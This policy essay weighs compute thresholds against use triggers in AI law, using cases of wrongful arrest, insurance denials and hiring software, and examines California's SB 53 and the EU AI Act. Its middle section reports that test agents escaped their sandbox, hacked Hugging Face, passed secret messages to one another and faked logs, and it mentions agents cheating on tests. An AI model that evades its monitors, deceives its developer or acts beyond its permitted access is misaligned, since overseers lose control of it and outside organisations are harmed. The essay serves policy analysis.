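Florida police arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. Facial recognition software had returned a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The score measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person.

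A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph out of a line-up. This was weak confirmation, because the software had already selected someone who looked like the suspect, while the other photographs showed random people. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. The ACLU, which represents Dillon in a lawsuit against the police, says officers also withheld evidence from the court. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), an employee had called the suspect a regular customer, and a search of licence-plate cameras had not found Dillon's car nearby.

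In other cases, officers ignored obvious differences between the suspect and the person they arrested. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for. Many police departments warn officers that a match isn't enough for an arrest. After another wrongful arrest, the sheriff's office in Jacksonville called the software "just one tool in a large toolbox", according to Common Dreams. Under a settlement with one of the men on the list, Detroit officers can no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a line-up. Indiana has passed a similar law.

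### Insurance and hiring tools in court

UnitedHealth is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide older Americans with public health benefits. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need nursing-facility care after leaving hospital. Former patients and their families accuse the company of using these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off coverage too early. Some had to pay up to $70,000 for further care, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

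UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff plan a patient's discharge and schedule reviews. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that care coordinators can approve care but not deny it, and that only physicians deny it, without relying on nH Predict. But according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the news site STAT found internal documents in which managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the projected number of days. If managers applied that goal to individual patients, a 20-day projection would leave less than five hours' leeway.

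The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This doesn't isolate the effect of nH Predict, because naviHealth's staff and software arrived together. The company says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute-care hospitals, so denials there could serve as a comparison. If they rose as sharply, the new reviewers or their instructions would be a more likely cause than the algorithm.

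The case has not reached trial. In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

Derek Mobley's case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for other companies, is also unresolved. In May 2025, a federal court provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over pursue age-discrimination claims together, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026, a judge allowed claims under California law to proceed, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

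### Estimated training compute

None of these systems has a published figure for training compute, so it has to be estimated. For a simple statistical model, the shortcut used for language models becomes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

Epic developed its original model with data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Assuming 100 inputs, 100 sets of readings per encounter and a generous 1,000 passes through the data:

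6 × 100 × (405,000 × 100) × 1,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP

At its full rated speed, a single A100 chip would finish this in less than a tenth of a second.

The estimate for the Dutch model assumes 50 weights, a million past applications and 1,000 passes. The face recognition estimate assumes a neural network that needs 20 billion operations to process a photograph and three times as many to learn from it, with 20 passes through 10 million photographs. The nH Predict estimate is the least certain because the court ruled that UnitedHealth did not have to hand over its data, rules or source code. It assumes 1,000 parameters, 10 million patient records and 1,000 passes. It would be far too low if the tool were a large neural network, but ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that nH Predict belongs to an earlier generation than ChatGPT.

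| System | Design | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, first version | Logistic regression | 2 × 10^13 | About 12 |
| Dutch childcare benefits model | Weighted risk factors | 3 × 10^11 | 13 to 14 |
| Robodebt | Fixed calculation | None | Not applicable |
| Police face recognition | Neural network (assumed) | 10^19 | About 6 |
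| nH Predict | Undisclosed | 6 × 10^13 | About 11 |

Even if every compute estimate were a thousand times too low, all these systems would remain far below the EU's threshold. A threshold low enough to include the Dutch model would also cover spam filters and many of the models students train for statistics homework. No training-compute threshold could cover Robodebt, because it did not use a trained model.

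### Model errors and other causes

A better model would have helped most in the Epic case, where the predictions were poor. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, but doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so some of its warnings came too late to be useful. Epic improved the model by changing its design and its definition of sepsis, and by using local data. All of this took very little compute by the standards of AI law.

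A perfect model would have helped Dutch parents much less. Even if it had flagged only applications that contained a mistake, the policy would still have required families to repay tens of thousands of euros over a missing signature. Robodebt's software did the arithmetic it was built to do, but the government was wrong to treat average income as proof of a debt.

In the wrongful arrests, the software matched the wrong person and officers trusted the match too much. A phone call to an employer or a check of travel records could often have prevented the arrest. More accurate software would produce fewer false matches, but officers might then check each match less carefully.

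The harm lasted much longer because people had no workable way to appeal. Dutch parents could not contest an accusation that nobody would explain to them. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited, even though her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time of the fraud.

In most of these cases, a person was supposed to check the system's output. The Dutch authorities had civil servants, the police had detectives and witnesses, and UnitedHealth says it had physicians. A law that only required a human to be involved would therefore have changed little. The reviewer also needs to know why the system flagged someone, have time to look for contrary evidence and be free to disagree.

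### Use triggers and existing law

A use trigger would have covered most of these systems, at least in principle. The table applies the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, although none of its duties existed when the Dutch and Australian governments set up their schemes.

| System | High-risk under the EU act? | Existing law that already applied |
|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model | Yes, if it needs outside assessment as a medical device | Negligence law; medical-device law, with exemptions for some software |
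| Dutch childcare benefits model | Yes, as a tool for deciding on public benefits | Data protection and anti-discrimination law |
| Robodebt | Probably not, despite its use for public benefits | Social security law |
| Police face recognition | Yes, as remote biometric identification | Constitutional limits on arrests; civil rights law |
| nH Predict | Unclear, as it helps a private insurer manage a public benefit | Contract law and Medicare rules |
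| Workday's screening tools | Yes, as tools for recruitment | Age and other employment discrimination law |

Robodebt would probably fall outside the act because a recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A government could therefore avoid the act's duties by replacing a trained model with a cruder formula. Legislators can close this gap by regulating automated decisions whether or not they involve AI. EU data protection law already does this, but its main restriction applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

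The nH Predict case shows another weakness of use triggers. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions, including those about insurance. UnitedHealth and the plaintiffs disagree about whether nH Predict plays that role. A company that calls its tool a mere guide can argue that a use trigger doesn't apply, and a regulator would need access to internal documents to prove otherwise.

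Existing law gave many of the victims some redress. Randal Reid, whom Georgia police jailed for nearly a week after a false match, received $200,000 from a Louisiana sheriff's office, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. Robodebt's victims won hundreds of millions of dollars. But redress came years after the harm, and the government ran Robodebt for four years even though it was illegal. A law with a use trigger can add checks before a system goes into service. Such a law would also need an enforcer independent of the agency being regulated, since Amnesty International found that oversight of the Dutch tax authorities had been fragmented and ineffective.

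### Incident databases

Individual cases can show that small systems cause serious harm, but not what share of all AI harm they cause. The AI Incident Database, the best-known incident database, takes suggestions from the public, mostly links to press articles. Its editors review them and group articles about the same event into one incident. Its pages on the Dutch scandal, for example, reproduce an interview with a mother who received a tax bill of over €100,000.

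This method works well for collecting examples but less well for establishing how a system worked. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Dutch case, *Incident 101*, lists the developer as unknown and says that the algorithm treated a second nationality as a risk factor. But according to Amnesty International, the model's only nationality criterion was whether an applicant had Dutch citizenship, so someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality would not have received points for the second.

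Sorting incidents by training compute would be harder still. Journalists rarely ask about it, public agencies may not know it, and developers of large models often keep it secret. A researcher can guess that a fraud score came from a small model and a chatbot's answer from a large one, but the fraud score may also come from a large model.

The failures that Raji and colleagues collected all date from before anyone had released a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. They therefore all came from systems below the threshold and can't be used to compare small models with large ones.

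Even a correctly sorted database would, like Raji and colleagues' collection, leave out the uses that went well, so no one could calculate failure rates from it. Suppose small decision systems make 1,000 serious errors in 10 million decisions, chatbots make 10,000 in 10 billion answers, and the press reports 1% of the small systems' errors and 5% of the chatbots'. The database would contain 10 incidents involving small systems and 500 involving chatbots, although the small systems fail a hundred times as often per use.

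Such differences in reporting are plausible. A chatbot user can post a screenshot within minutes, whereas the Dutch model had been running for about five years when the scandal became public in 2018. Wrongful arrests can also take years to reach the ACLU's list. Kimberlee Williams was added about five years after her arrest, and Maryland police had not told the court that they were relying on face recognition. The fifteen known cases are therefore a minimum.

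Counting incidents also ignores their size. The Dutch scandal, with tens of thousands of victims, counts the same as a wrongful arrest with one main victim. Critics of compute thresholds therefore can't use incident counts to show that small systems do most of the harm, nor can defenders use them to show the opposite if chatbots come to dominate the databases.

### Chatbot lawsuits and rare disasters

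Some of the most serious recent allegations concern large general-purpose models. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over months of conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility but acknowledged that month that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Outsiders have estimated that GPT-4o, the model the boy used, was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which would put it above the EU's threshold and below the American one.

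The lawsuit complicates critics' argument that present harm comes from small systems and that compute thresholds address only hypothetical dangers, because it concerns a real death and a model large enough for the EU's threshold to cover. It also supports their view that reliability matters, since the alleged failure happened in ordinary use and involved no weapon or escape from human control. The state laws' catastrophic-risk duties would not cover one user's death even if their threshold were low enough to include GPT-4o. The EU's requirement to report serious incidents is more relevant because the AI Act defines them to include a death.

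Defenders of compute thresholds also reply that past cases can't measure the risk of a rare catastrophe. Models above 10^25 FLOP have been available to the public for less than four years. If the chance of a disaster were 1% a year, there would be a 96% chance of four years without one. Even if the risk were 50% a year, that chance would be 6%. To rule out a 1% annual risk with 95% confidence from a clean record alone, regulators would have to wait about 300 years, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

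The same arithmetic means that a clean record is not evidence of danger, so defenders of compute thresholds have to support their estimates in other ways, such as tests of what models can do and studies of near misses. Critics can show without a forecast that the 450,000 people who received false debt notices deserved better protection.

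## What happened when compute thresholds became law

The first well-known test of California's SB 53 came just over six months after the law took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing internally had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models and data. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

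The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of that office told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Snow was talking about how serious an incident has to be before a developer must report it, not whether the models were large enough to meet SB 53's compute threshold.

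### The definition of a reportable incident

SB 53 uses the 10^26 figure to determine who must report. The duty applies to every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue. An analysis by the California State Assembly gives the deadlines as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. A separate definition determines what they must report. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

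1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

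The most detailed legal analysis of the case is Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They point out that the first three kinds all require actual harm. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the fourth could apply. They consider each of its conditions uncertain.

In July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found, according to Mission Local, that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The case that the agents were deceptive is therefore stronger now than when Snow spoke.

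Sources disagree about SB 53's evaluation clause. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. The exclusion covers tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, such as a test of whether a model will lie to its monitors. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability inside a closed environment, and as far as anyone knows, it did not plan for an attack on a real company.

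The last condition is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena accept that a model able to hack on its own can do more damage, but so can most models more capable than their predecessors. This break-in fell far short of a catastrophe on the scale the state laws define. Snow's reported answer did not identify which condition the incident failed to meet. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local only that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

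| Condition for a report under the fourth category | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| The model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train | Not publicly known for either model |
| It deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Arguable in July, stronger since the August investigation |
| It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | Probably met |
| The deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

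Compute matters only in the first row, and neither Snow's reported answer nor Arnold and Llerena's analysis relies on it. The last condition would have been just as doubtful with a threshold of 10^25 or even 10^20 FLOP.

The first row could still decide another case. If most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as McCandlish says, a similar break-in by one of them might not be reportable, however serious it was. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

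### Information the state did not receive

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the definition is circular. The government is supposed to learn from incident reports whether a model deceived its developer or revealed a new danger, but a developer has to report only if it already knows that both happened. In this case, much of the evidence about deception came from an investigation that OpenAI had chosen to allow, within limits it set. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response.

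Even if a report had been mandatory, the state laws would have required little more than the date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. They would also want to know how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents had received, how quickly OpenAI noticed and whether there had been earlier warnings. The answers could change how worrying the incident looks. If the environment was badly built, the escape is weaker evidence of the agents' ability and stronger evidence of OpenAI's carelessness.

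A reporting duty also depends on the developer noticing that something has gone wrong. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

SB 53 does give the state some information about unreleased models. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill provides for reports on the catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, and exempts those reports and incident reports from the state's public-records law. Officials may therefore know more than the public. But a risk assessment contains a developer's predictions, which are a poor substitute for a report of actual events.

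The case for a narrow definition is that a broad one could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Suppose a developer runs a million test tasks a day and its agents cheat on 1% of them. If every instance counted, the state would receive 10,000 reports a day from one company. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the most worrying events, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control, even if nobody was harmed. They would also include events that reveal unexpected abilities in biology or hacking, or failures in a company's security. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, and developers could combine and anonymise some of them.

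Arnold and Llerena's reasoning is similar to Heim and Koessler's argument that crude triggers should impose only light duties. A short confidential report is a small burden on a developer, so a law can require one for many kinds of incident and keep narrow definitions for more burdensome duties. Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to be able to refine the definition, since a surprising event may be well understood a year later.

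### SB 1047 and the same threshold

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, the earlier bill, would have covered the break-in. Both bills used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so if Wiener is right, coverage depended on the bills' duties and definitions rather than on the threshold.

SB 1047 defined a safety incident more broadly than SB 53. Its definition included a model acting without a user's request, and nobody had to be hurt. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as under SB 53.

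The case for SB 1047's other duties is stronger. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy organisation that supports AI safety laws, argues that the bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. But the audits would not have begun until 2026, and nobody knows whether an auditor would have found the weakness before July. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 was designed to change as threats evolved.

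Despite the gap in SB 53, the state could still act after the fact. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, seeking to hold it responsible for attacks by its agents. A court can decide whether OpenAI is liable without an incident report, but a lawsuit gives officials no early warning.

### California's review

In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had originally opposed SB 53 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

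Newsom ordered a review in September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the reasons, including agents defeating their developers' security protocols and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. Four outside experts advised on the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state released on November 18.

McCandlish says that this review blames California's reliance on the 10^26 threshold. But according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. It would also let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. None of the recommendations, as announced, names a compute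 figure, and neither do any in a longer list from the news organisation CalMatters, which appears in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

McCandlish's description and the state's are compatible, because criticism of the threshold could be the reason for the recommendation on scope. The state would set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would remove the compute trigger for those standards, and a start-up selling a small résumé screener would have to meet them. But the same announcement refers to independent oversight for "powerful AI models", and CalMatters says the duty to demonstrate a working shutdown would apply to developers of large AI systems. The legislature would still have to define "powerful" and "large", and training compute is one obvious way to do it.

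Another recommendation would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This differs from training compute. If a company ran thousands of copies of an existing model as researchers, none of that computing would count towards that model's training total. A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP could therefore contribute a great deal to developing its successors without coming under SB 53.

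The review recommends cutting the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours. New York's RAISE Act already sets a 72-hour deadline, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California's does. A shorter deadline would have made no difference for a break-in that nobody had to report, so the recommendation to widen reporting matters more.

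None of this is law yet. California's legislators return on December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

A week before the state released its review, a large group of policy researchers, including Ziosi and Scott Singer, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment with advice on how to carry out SB 53. The paper presents the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy, in which companies disclose how they manage risk and the government checks what they say. It lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California must make early on. The Hugging Face case is awkward for this approach because, although the public has learned a good deal about the incident, the information came mainly from the two companies involved and from investigators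 whom OpenAI admitted voluntarily.

### The dispute over 10^25

While California reviewed its law, Anthropic was promoting a federal bill for large developers that set a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. David Sacks attacked the draft in October. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks repeated the objection on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes, Sacks argued that the costs could fall on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage.

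Start-ups can afford a training run of 10^25 operations. On Heim and Koessler's assumptions, one cost about $7 million in 2024, and it would now cost about $3.4 million if the cost of computing has since fallen by 30% a year. Sacks's phrase "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to justify. The projections in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* imply that lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028, and one large company could account for many of them. But Sacks did say "eventually", and the number would keep growing if the threshold stayed the same.

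A start-up's compliance costs would also depend on whether the law considers anything besides compute. Suppose a company with $20 million in yearly revenue trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under a law that relied on compute alone, it would have the same duties as OpenAI. If Congress copied California's two tiers and changed only the compute figure, the company would have to report incidents and publish some information about its model, but it would avoid the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A lower compute threshold with a revenue test would therefore answer much of Sacks's objection, but a small company that trained a dangerous model would also avoid those heavier duties.

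Companies might also change their behaviour to stay outside a law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports concern that SB 53's thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could cut it by a tenth and avoid SB 53 altogether, with little loss of performance. So far there is no good evidence that anyone has done this. Anthropic is asking for a threshold that would cover more of its own models, which suggests that it did not keep most of its 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP to avoid the law.

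Lowering the threshold would help with capable models that developers train efficiently, but it would not make the Hugging Face break-in reportable unless Congress also broadened the definition of an incident.

### The EU's experience

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A developer whose model reaches it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk. There is little public evidence yet of how many developers have notified the Commission or contested a classification, so it is unclear from the EU's experience whether the threshold covers too many harmless models.

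The Commission has had to decide who counts as the developer when one company modifies another's model. This matters for Sacks's argument because a start-up that fine-tunes a huge open model could inherit the original developer's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company generally takes on those duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third would be 10^25 FLOP, far more than most start-ups use for fine-tuning. A federal law with a lower threshold would need a similar rule.

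The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could go unreported in Europe too, unless regulators interpret the act in light of its purpose. Its other examples of the risk are a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

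Two definitions in the act help explain this. A serious incident must lead to certain harms, such as death, serious damage to property or a violation of fundamental rights. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. One of the two OpenAI models was unreleased, so OpenAI could argue that the duty did not cover it. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, yet lawyers can dispute whether either law required a report. This is further evidence that the compute figure was not the main obstacle.

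If European regulators do receive such reports, American officials may benefit. Arnold and Llerena note that the act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. They find it strange that some American state laws restrict what officials can pass on about companies' internal use of models, since the federal government would usually have to deal with a threat to national security.

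### Hypothetical dangers and real incidents

In 2024, eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", Mission Local reports. Hooker and van der Geest made similar complaints about compute thresholds. Since then, agents from a leading developer have attacked another company without instruction, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Newsom's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing and exploited weaknesses on other platforms. *Trust but Verify* states that previously hypothetical risks have become "serious, documented concerns".

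These incidents refute the charge that frontier laws address only imaginary dangers, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less harm than Australia's Robodebt scheme. A critic who would put Robodebt's victims first can accept everything known about OpenAI's agents without changing priorities.

The break-in was also partly a reliability failure. OpenAI gave its agents a test, and they looked for the answers in another company's systems. AISI and Gray Swan measure this kind of cheating, but in this case it had a real victim. A less capable agent with the same tendency would probably have stayed inside the test environment. Laws that treat reliability and capability as separate problems could miss dangers that arise from the two together.

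A typical use trigger would not have helped, because OpenAI was testing its own models and had not deployed them for hiring, medicine or any other listed use. A compute threshold can apply before a model has any customers, which is a clear advantage for incidents like this one. SB 53 failed later, because the incident did not fit its definition of what a developer must report. The legislature could fix that by rewriting one definition, but doing so would not bring a small fraud detector or asylum screener under SB 53, because the developer of such a system never meets the compute trigger.

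Defenders of thresholds still have reason to worry about the result. Heim and Koessler's first filter is useful only if someone examines the models it selects, and SB 53 leaves most of that work to the developers. Newsom had warned that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security. People who had heard that California required AI companies to report serious incidents would probably have expected the requirement to cover this one.

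California's experience only partly supports the claim that frontier laws displace laws about present harm. CalMatters reports that Newsom signed dozens of AI bills in September 2026, including measures to protect children, workers and people living near data centres, so the legislature kept passing other AI laws after SB 53. The state's November review, though, concentrated on dangerous models and on AI that improves itself. None of the recommendations CalMatters lists deals specifically with software that wrongly refuses someone a benefit or a job, although baseline standards for all AI companies could cover it if legislators write them that way.

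## Laws that combine compute and use triggers

The European Union and South Korea each have one AI law with both a compute trigger and a use trigger. California has put the two triggers in separate laws, while Colorado's law has only a use trigger. Comparing the four jurisdictions is a way to test the critics' claim that laws about frontier models displace laws about present harm.

### High-risk uses in the EU

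The EU AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A model is what training produces, and a system is a finished product built around one or more models, such as a hiring tool with a database of applicants and a method of ranking them. The act's use trigger applies to systems, and its compute trigger applies to general-purpose models.

*Article 6*, on the European Commission's website, classifies a system as high-risk if it is a product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. A system is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Neither text mentions training compute or any other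 measure of a model's size.

The list's entry on employment includes software that filters job applications. Another entry covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, which is what the Dutch childcare model helped to do. Van der Geest's hypothetical asylum screener would also count, because the list includes systems that help officials examine asylum applications.

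Specific entries also leave gaps. The entry on health insurance mentions risk assessment and pricing, but not decisions about whether to pay for a patient's care. Under draft guidance from the European Commission, a system that evaluates whether someone is eligible for preventive screening is high-risk, but one that only identifies people who need preventive care is not, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude patients. A hospital could therefore make the second system high-risk by changing what staff do with the results.

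A provider, meaning the company that develops a system or has it developed, can claim an exemption for a listed use that poses no significant risk. Software may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but has to document the decision and register the system. Systems that profile people by evaluating things like their behaviour or performance at work can never be exempted, so most résumé screeners would not qualify.

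Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data and meet requirements for accuracy and robustness. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes these duties as addressing risks such as "bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy". The duties are close to what the reliability-focused critics want.

### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

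The act's rules on general-purpose models are in a separate chapter. All developers of these models have some duties, and those whose models pose systemic risk have more. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training takes more than 10^25 FLOP.

Compute is therefore only evidence that a model meets the legal test. The European Commission's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It calls training compute only "one of the relevant approximations". The bar set by this definition rises as the most advanced models improve, but the threshold remains 10^25 FLOP until someone changes it. A new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4, would exceed the threshold even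 if it were no more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023.

To rebut the presumption, the developer of such a model has to prove under the European Commission's *Article 52* that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If its arguments fall short, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the higher tier. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, the Commission's guidelines require these arguments to concern the model's capabilities. A developer could point to poor results on difficult benchmarks, but saying that customers only use the model to write advertisements would probably not be enough.

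The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a related measure such as cost or energy use
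- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

EU law presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This partly meets the critics' demands, because the number of people a system affects is one of the four factors in their account of harm. The criteria for designating a model leave out the other three, which are how often it errs in use, how much people trust it and what happens when it is wrong. Designation also applies only to general-purpose models, so it cannot cover a single-purpose system such as a fraud detector.

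A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. It does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, usually within three months. The Digital Omnibus rewrote dozens of other provisions in 2026 but left the articles on systemic risk unchanged.

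### A large model in a high-risk product

The two triggers can apply to the same product. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a software company builds a résumé screener on it, and a retailer uses the screener to reject applicants. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the provider of a model and the provider of a system can be different companies, and that each can have its own duties.

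| Company | Legal role | Main duties | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, prevent theft | European Commission |
| Software company | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data, ensure accuracy, document the system | National authority |
| Retailer | Deployer (user) of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, provide human oversight | National authority |

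Compute affects only the duties in the first row. If the software company had trained its own small model, the duties in the other two rows would be the same. If it had used the large model for a recipe app, only the developer's duties and some transparency rules would remain.

The software company cannot easily check a screener's accuracy if it knows little about the model inside. The European Commission's *Article 25* therefore requires the company and the model's supplier to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. This duty is the main link between the two halves of the act, because it entitles those responsible for a system's everyday errors to information and access from the company that trained the model.

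Duties can also move from one company to another. If the retailer turned an ordinary chatbot into a résumé screener, the retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties in the second row. The chatbot's original provider would have to cooperate by sharing documents, known limitations and "failure modes". The Digital Omnibus spelled out this duty to cooperate and added fines for breaking it.

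But the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The retailer would then be responsible for the accuracy of a model it knew almost nothing about. That may discourage careful employers from using chatbots this way, but it does little to help applicants whom less careful employers have already rejected.

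Supervision is simpler when one company makes both the model and the system, because the Commission's AI Office then supervises both, except in areas such as critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. For the screener in the table, a national authority would examine the product and the Commission would examine the model, so they would have to exchange information to trace an error to its source.

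Only the first row of the table is in force today. The duties of the software company and the retailer, and the rules in Article 25, begin in December 2027.

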